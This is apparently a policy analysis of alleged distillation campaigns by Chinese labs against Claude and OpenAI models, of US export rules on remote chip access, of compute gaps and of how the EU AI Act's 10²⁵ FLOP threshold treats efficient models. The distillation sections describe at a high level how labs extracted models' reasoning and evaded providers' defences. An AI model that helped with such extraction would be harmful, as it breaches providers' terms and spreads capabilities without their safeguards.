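Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need about 3.3 times as much as it has to catch up.

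### What a student does not get

Small student models have trouble retaining broad abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same range of abilities. Facts are especially hard to pass on, and OpenAI's mini models often do badly on questions that require a lot of recall.

Developers can also choose training examples that resemble popular tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still preferred Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

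A student model trained only on finished answers also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that distils therefore still has to build practice tasks and find the chips to run them. Distillation is also more useful for catching up with a rival than for overtaking it, because the stronger model has to exist first.

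### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences.

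Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the three companies had mainly sought help with reasoning, programming and using software tools, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

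Later accusations involved larger figures. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, includes a June accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The table converts exchanges to tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the rough figure Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

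| Accused | Date of accusation (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | June | 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | September | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

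The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even the smaller totals could matter, since DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens and Lambert thought that 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges became training data.

Anthropic says that it identified the laboratories with high confidence and that industry partners confirmed some of its findings. SCSP describes the counts as allegations that no independent party has verified.

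DeepSeek had addressed part of the charge in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models, but that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers those models had generated. Alibaba denied a separate allegation about chip supply, according to SCSP. When Reuters asked Moonshot and Z.ai about distillation in November 2026, neither responded immediately. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

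### Washington's response

The United States government took up the accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

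A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who was extracting capabilities from American models and would require a public list. Officials would then vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List, the trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion would give Washington something to bargain with. Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

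Pressure increased after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The following day Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. A presidential memorandum that year, NSPM-11, also directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect American models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

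Fedasiuk supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation itself. Any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a government could not enforce such a ban, and it would protect two or three leading companies from everyone else. Just Security notes that sanctions would also burden American cloud providers and raise difficult questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

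American developers exchange some security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what they shared about distillation. A laboratory that one company had shut out could turn to another company's models.

### Tighter safeguards by November 2026

Anthropic's February announcement listed several defences, including software that detects suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on some customers, and changes that make a model's output less useful for training without harming ordinary users. The model's reasoning is an obvious thing to protect, because a student model can learn every step from it. Without it, the student has to find the steps that lead to the final answer itself, which brings back much of the trial and error that distillation avoids. In September 2026 OpenAI said that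 users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

By November, safeguards against distillation were reportedly slowing Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. Two people said it was behind schedule, and one attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. The same person said a new American rule on overseas data centres could delay the model into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

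Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, a developer short of compute has made a large gain in efficiency. But a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily do less arithmetic, because it can use the same parameters several times for each token.

*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Reuters report, in which a person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed the company's work. Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

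This is weak evidence for the cause of GLM-5.5's delay. One unnamed person gave the explanation and called it partial, and a model of that size could easily run late for lack of chips. Moonshot's search for substitutes is more informative, because it suggests that the company needed what it was trying to replace. The search also shows that safeguards at two companies protect less when comparable models are available elsewhere.

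### How much earlier efficiency was borrowed

Anthropic argues that observers have misread the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as evidence that innovation can overcome export controls. In its view, that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic supports the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, and it offers no estimate of how much worse their models would have been without Claude.

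Some of DeepSeek's efficiency comes from V3's design, which anyone can inspect in the published model. Its small cache and low number of operations per token would be the same whatever text V3 had learned from. Distillation can, however, inflate the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and most measures of algorithmic progress are based on that ratio. Mertens and colleagues, for instance, counted the benefit of a stronger teacher model as part of a company's own efficiency.

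R1 is the most disputed case. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created the model through a distillation attack. Fedasiuk attributes R1's gains mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. The published experiments support Fedasiuk's account, since R1-Zero made most of its gains in mathematics without any worked solutions to copy. V3, the model R1-Zero was built on, may still have been trained on output from OpenAI's models, either picked up from web pages or obtained more directly. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and did not connect them to V3 or R1.

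Epoch AI also mentions evidence from the words and phrases that different models overuse, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

The case that developers gained from distilling stronger models is stronger for the models of 2026, because the alleged volumes are much larger and two developers reportedly slowed down when access became harder. Open models have also been catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they say began the period of AI agents. They name distillation and reverse engineering among the reasons. The trend began earlier, with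 Meta's Llama 3.1, so it does not depend on Chinese developers. SCSP, which is highly critical of the Chinese companies, concedes that test scores cannot separate a laboratory's own progress from what it gained through distillation.

Just Security similarly concludes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any individual company. The House bill would require the government to investigate this. Researchers could also measure distillation's effect by training the same model with and without text from a teacher model, but only the accused companies know which text they used.

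If distillation contributes even modestly to the efficiency of Chinese models, less of that efficiency can be attributed to compute scarcity. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one while using a tenth of the training compute, and distillation accounts for a threefold saving. That leaves a factor of 3.3 to explain. Algorithmic efficiency ordinarily improves threefold a year, so a Chinese model released a year after its American rival would be close to the trend.

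Scarcity may still have encouraged distillation, since a developer with few chips has more to gain from learning from a stronger model. But distillation replaces the developer's own compute with compute that someone else has already used, which is different from inventing a method that needs less. It could even reduce the pressure to invent such methods. If it does, better safeguards against distillation should push Chinese developers to find more of their own, and GLM-5.4 could be an early example.

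### Access to the teacher as a point of control

Distillation weakens thresholds based on training compute because the student's total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could reach a capability that normally takes 10²⁵ FLOP with about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A law can require developers to count the compute used to generate the training text, but that is small compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

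Export controls also do little to stop the distillation step itself. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on 130 billion tokens, roughly MiniMax's alleged total, takes about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of V3's pre-training compute. Anthropic argues that extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. But the controls have more effect on the pre-training and reinforcement learning that the student model still needs.

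The teacher's owner has more direct control. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can exclude people from using it, and this excludability is one of the properties that make chips governable. The developer can refuse customers, hide the model's reasoning or keep its strongest model to itself. These measures reduce sales and make the model less useful to honest customers, and they cannot prevent all copying. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. In his memorandum, Kratsios acknowledges that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports.

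A regulator that wants to contain a dangerous capability would therefore need to know who can query the few models that have it, as well as who owns large clusters. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, so the capability could spread to models that refuse fewer harmful requests.

Restricting access to a model no longer works as a control once a developer publishes the weights of a comparably strong one. Anyone can then run that model privately and train on its full output probabilities, and no owner can withdraw permission. Just Security cites an analysis which found that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories were already spreading to others through open-weight releases and published designs. At the pace that Cloutier and colleagues measured, an open model matches a leading model on tests after about five or six months.

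## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until late 2026, American export controls restricted who could buy an advanced chip and where a supplier could send it, but not who could use it over the internet. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Commerce Department closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect at once and that officials can revise after public comment. The debate over Chinese efficiency had paid little attention to rented chips, so it is unclear how scarce compute had really been for Chinese developers. The rule could make it much scarcer in 2027.

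### What the rule requires

The gap dated from January 2009, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries that the same chips could not be shipped to without a licence. By contrast, the bureau says that Chinese companies and their subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023 to buy chips abroad, although Quartz (2026) reports that it is unresolved whether some subsidiaries obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without one.

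The new rule controls the supply of chips to data centres rather than forbidding renting itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials decide applications case by case.

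Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,824 units. The limit is therefore

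12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

That is a low limit for a leading developer. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take 758 H100s about 146 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years at 40 percent of peak speed. But the limit is fixed, so developers will be able to do more within it as training methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model as good as V3 on those chips would take about 49 days after one year.

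The limit also allows most research on methods. It is higher than the combined speed of any set-up that Barnett found had been used to develop the innovations in Llama 3 and V3. A developer restricted to 758 H100s could still run almost any one of those experiments, but it could not run many at once or repeat the best ones at full scale.

The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that operate as a unit. Smaller amounts of compute at separate sites are enough for answering users' questions, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

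The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing. Another gap is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis.

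The rule also now requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier reports the sale. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chip designs manufactured abroad.

### How scarce compute had been

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues described drew about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, not counting cooling. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips. The true number of chips is probably lower because newer chips draw more power, but each one also performs more computation.

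The estimate relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders cannot fully check it. The public evidence is trade statistics, which Nanos and colleagues say indicate at least $11 billion of such chips in 2026. They infer an average price of about $400,000 a server from the same statistics, which implies 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are not restricted. Nanos and colleagues infer from the high average price that many of the machines contained AI chips. This inference is reasonable but does not give an exact count.

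These totals do not include rented chips. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business after the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. That sum, one indication of the rental market's size, would rent about 200,000 Nvidia B300 chips for one year or 50,000 for four at the late-November rate of $7.19 per chip per hour. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so the number of chips could be higher.

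Chinese developers had far more advanced compute than the export rules alone would suggest. This weakens the claim that extreme scarcity produced their efficient models of 2025 and 2026. It also weakens the claim that the controls had failed, because much of the compute behind those models may have come from chips that the controls were meant to withhold or did not yet cover.

A company can still be short of chips even when the national total is high. According to the unconfirmed minutes of Liang Wenfeng's 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-series chips, a tiny share of the chips that SemiAnalysis believes reached China.

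### The first weeks

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. In that case, Kimi K4 would not appear until mid-2027. If every release takes the same amount of compute, a doubled interval means that roughly half of Moonshot's compute was in foreign data centres. Moonshot could avoid the delay by training a smaller model, so the forecast also depends on what kind of model it wants to build.

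DeepSeek has reportedly limited its free service to save compute. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that the service was cutting off long conversations and had imposed daily caps and a new maximum message length. DeepSeek had designed V4 to process long texts with much less compute, but that evidently did not free enough capacity to meet demand. The limits may have nothing to do with the rule, since growing demand alone can leave a popular free service short of chips.

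Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia quickly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the rule. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

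The hourly rent for a B300 fell by 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The loss of Chinese customers could have caused this, but so could new supply, and part of the fall may have come before the rule. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If American developers take over the capacity that Chinese customers used, the rule will give them more compute as well as leaving their Chinese rivals with less.

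### GLM-5.4: a claim of fourfold efficiency

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect. The company says the model, which has 750 billion parameters, matches others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If so, that is a 2.7-fold to fourfold reduction in parameters. If training compute fell by the same factor, that would equal 11 to 15 months of progress at the ordinary rate of threefold a year.

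There are good reasons not to equate the two. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, so the total should include the compute used to pre-train that model. Having fewer parameters also does not always mean doing less arithmetic. Z.ai itself made the comparison with larger models. An independent test would have to run GLM-5.4 against models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters on unfamiliar tasks and record how many operations each used per answer.

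Z.ai has a record of strong results. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reports that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese release to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. That result makes the claim for GLM-5.4 more believable but does not measure GLM-5.4's efficiency.

The gain, whatever its size, cannot be a response to the November rule, because four days is too short to design and train such a model. It could be a response to earlier shortages or to the prospect of tighter controls. A company short of training compute would reuse an existing model, but reuse also makes sense for any company that wants to release a new model quickly.

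### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Chinese developers can also respond to a shortage of American chips by switching to domestic ones. The main candidates are Huawei's Ascend chips. Experts quoted by the news agency AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing a stronger incentive to speed up its own chip development.

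DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips. Running a finished model is the easiest task to move to new hardware because a small group of chips can serve users independently of the rest. If one group fails, the provider loses only that group's capacity. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, so a fault in one can stop them all. DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips and failed.

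Engineers have reportedly carried out post-training, a step between the two, on about 1,000 Ascend chips. DeepSeek's figures for R1 and V3 indicate what a cluster of this size could do. The table below assumes, for illustration, that each chip works either as fast as an H800 or a third as fast.

| Task | H800 chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips at H800 speed | Time at a third of that speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
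| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 4 days | 13 days |
| V3's pre-training | 2.664 million | 111 days | 333 days |

A thousand Ascend chips, even if they were slow, would be enough for reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero, but they would be poorly suited to pre-training a leading model of 2027, which would take far more compute than V3 did. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips in 2027. If it succeeds, it will have solved a problem it failed to solve before, and American control over Nvidia's sales will matter less to its largest training runs.

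A successful switch would be a response to scarcity, but it would not reduce the number of operations needed for training. It could even slow research on more efficient training methods, since engineers who adapt software to new chips have less time for it. That would match the pattern Liu and colleagues found among domestic suppliers after the 2007 restrictions.

### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group's study *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how American policy could change the balance between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

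In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports to China. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American chips but channels their access through the large American cloud companies. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy would be coherent unless smuggling and unregulated remote access end.

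| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if China greatly expands chip production | US lead in 2030 if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7× | 3× | 5× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 5× | 17× |

According to the study, strict enforcement doubles the lead in 2027 from 6× to 12×. If US compute is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would lose half of theirs, so smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s would make up about half of the Chinese supply projected without enforcement. The result of IFP's earlier calculation also depended strongly on exports and smuggling, although it counted a single year's production rather than all installed chips.

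By 2030 the result depends as much on how fast Chinese factories expand as on American policy. Strict enforcement gives the United States more than three times the lead it would have under the transactional policy if the factories expand slowly, but less than twice the lead if they expand quickly.

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that policy and production are linked because tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. In the scenarios, if strict enforcement brought about the rapid expansion in production and the transactional policy prevented it, the American lead in 2030 would be 5× under either policy, though the United States would still have had a larger lead in the years before.

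The two sides also disagree about how much those years matter. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, and that whoever develops such systems first could gain a decisive advantage. On that view, a 12× lead in 2027 matters more than the position in 2030. Huang and his allies regard self-improving AI as another step in ordinary development, so they see less value in a temporary lead.

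Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle in which neither policy prevails, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The capability gap

Chinese models are closer to American ones than these ratios might suggest. V4-Pro is an estimated three to six months behind on reasoning tests, and open models took an estimated 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Liang reportedly gave investors a longer estimate of the lag, 12 to 18 months.

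The test-based estimates probably understate the gap in ordinary use. Liang may have had a broader idea of capability in mind, or reasons to stress how much money DeepSeek needed. The gap seems to have been about half a year on tests and perhaps a year or more in general use.

A simple calculation connects the compute gap with the capability gap. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year and the follower has 1/*k* as much. If both use equally good methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

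ln *k* / ln *G* years

With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, *G* is 15. A sixfold gap then means a lag of about 8 months, and a twelvefold gap means 11 months. The 8-month lag roughly matches the measured gaps, though it is somewhat longer than the lag in the test results. Distillation, better Chinese methods or more training aimed at the tests could explain the difference.

The calculation treats a country's total compute as a guide to the size of its largest training runs. This is a strong assumption, because a government or company that concentrated its chips in one laboratory could produce a much better model than the national ratio implies. The calculation is still useful as a baseline for 2027. If scarcity has no effect on methods, doubling the compute gap should add about three months to the lag.

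### Predictions for 2027

If scarcity spurs innovation, Chinese methods should improve faster than American ones and reduce that delay. If scarcity mainly slows innovation, they should improve more slowly and add to it. The table shows the same calculation for strict enforcement. It starts from a sixfold gap in compute and equally good methods, and assumes that American efficiency triples during the year.

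| Chinese efficiency gain in 2027 | Gap in effective compute afterwards | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6× (scarcity spurs innovation enough to make up the loss) | 6× | 8 months |
| 3× (no effect) | 12× | 11 months |
| 1.6× (scarcity slows research) | 22.5× | 14 months |

The 1.6× in the last row is only an example. Whitfill and colleagues' model implied that rate for a slowdown in compute growth from 5× to 2× a year.

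Test scores alone will barely distinguish these cases, because the outcomes are only three months apart and existing estimates of the lag range from three to 18 months. Longer intervals between releases would not distinguish them either, since a developer with less compute takes longer to train a model of a given size whether or not its methods are improving. Free-use limits like DeepSeek's are some evidence about the supply of inference compute, but not about research.

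The spur hypothesis would gain support if the capability Chinese developers get from each unit of training compute rose more than it did for well-supplied developers who publish their methods. Independent researchers would have to confirm this with models whose training compute they can estimate. The evidence would be stronger if the new methods addressed the shortage that the rule created, for example by letting developers train one large model across several small, separate sites, or get reliable results from a few hundred chips before committing to a large run.

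The brake hypothesis predicts that Chinese laboratories will develop fewer new methods and rely more on published ones. It also predicts that their methods will fall behind mainly in large models, because the laboratories will still have enough compute for small experiments. A Chinese developer might continue to do well with models of 30 billion parameters while its largest models gain less than expected from each increase in size.

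Other changes will make the results hard to interpret. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, so slower Chinese progress could result from less distillation rather than less access to chips. Faster progress could come from licences from Washington or better Ascend chips. It would be most informative to compare Chinese laboratories that had relied heavily on rented foreign chips with those that had mostly used chips in China. Both groups face the same safeguards, but the first loses much more compute under the rule. Researchers would need to know how much each company had rented, and check that the two groups had been improving at similar rates before November 2026.

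Models released in early 2027 will provide little evidence about either hypothesis, because their developers will have chosen the methods and done much of the training before the rule applied. Existing services can continue until at least 17 February, and a large model takes months to train, so the first major Chinese models developed mostly under the new limits are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

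## The European Union's compute threshold applied to efficient models

The American data-centre rule limits the chips a developer can use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 took far less than that and V4-Pro came within about 3 percent of it, so the two models are a good test of how well a fixed threshold works when training is efficient.

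### The presumption and the power to designate

The Act's rules for language models apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every developer that offers one in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties apply wherever the developer is based.

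A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when the cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which usually means before the main training run because they plan their compute in advance. They can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but they must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

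The threshold has not changed. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and shows no amendments to the article from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article still requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. V3 and R1 have until August 2027 to comply because DeepSeek released them before the duties began in August 2025. V4 has no such grace period, since DeepSeek's release log dates its preview to 24 April 2026 and V4-Pro's general release to 13 August.

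### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the main guide to calculating a model's compute. They do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Need not count |
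| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights built into the model | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
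| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

A mixture-of-experts design lowers the compute total counted under these rules because the model performs fewer operations. Training with 8-bit numbers leaves the total unchanged, since the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. The total also excludes compute used for longer reasoning after release.

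When a developer distills a model, little of the teacher model's compute counts toward the threshold. Suppose MiniMax trained on the roughly 130 billion tokens that Anthropic accused it of extracting, and that the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token. Generating the text would have taken 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.3 percent of the threshold. The far larger compute used to train the teacher would not count. Compute used to generate text that a developer collects from public web pages would not count either. DeepSeek says answers from OpenAI's models got into V3's training data this way.

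Later work by the same developer counts as part of the same model, so the compute used for R1 and V3.2 adds to V3's total. A company cannot restart the count by renaming an update. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties under the Act only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 180 times the estimated compute of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so an outside company could have turned V3 into a reasoning model without taking on those duties.

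The one-third rule may also leave a gap for models just below the threshold. If another company trained V4-Pro with a further 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined total would be about 1.07 × 10²⁵. That company would have used only a tenth of the original compute, so it would not count as the developer of the resulting model. The guidelines do not clearly assign the combined total to DeepSeek either.

### Where DeepSeek's models fall

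*DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash. The rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives these totals:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Share of threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
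| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |

V3 stays below the threshold even with its later versions included. An unofficial web page, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, reports that V3.2 was trained on another 944 billion tokens and that its post-training used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. If post-training used exactly 10 percent, these additions bring the total to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

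V4-Pro's estimated training compute is only 3 × 10²³ FLOP below the threshold. Rounding in the published figures cannot account for that gap, because even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would give 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the six-operations rule omits several sources of compute that could bring the total above the threshold.

The rule omits the compute used for attention. DeepSeek's count for V3, which includes it, was about 13 percent higher than the rule's estimate. An excess a quarter that size would put V4-Pro over the threshold. V4's attention takes much less compute than V3's for a text of a given length, but DeepSeek built V4 for far longer texts, so V3's percentage may not apply to it. The count of active parameters may also omit a small extra module that DeepSeek trains to predict further ahead.

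Private synthetic data could close the gap to the threshold only in large amounts. If V3 had generated the data, this would have taken about 4 trillion tokens, an eighth of V4-Pro's training set.

Post-training compute is harder to judge. At eight operations per active parameter per token, the figure Epoch AI used for R1-Zero, reinforcement learning would push V4-Pro over the threshold after about 760 billion tokens, roughly 36 times as many as R1-Zero generated. The unofficial page gives no figure for V4's post-training compute but describes it as comparable in scale to V3.2's. If that means 10 percent of pre-training operations, V4-Pro's total is about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. If it means 10 percent of pre-training chip time, the share of operations could be much smaller, as it was for R1-Zero.

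The guidelines are also unclear about V4's training method. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. It then trained the final model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists give to each token. The specialists are teachers, so DeepSeek could argue that their training need not count towards the threshold. The Commission could reply that the specialists are later versions of the same pre-trained model and that their compute plainly contributed to the final product. Whether much of V4's reinforcement learning counts may depend on which reading is right.

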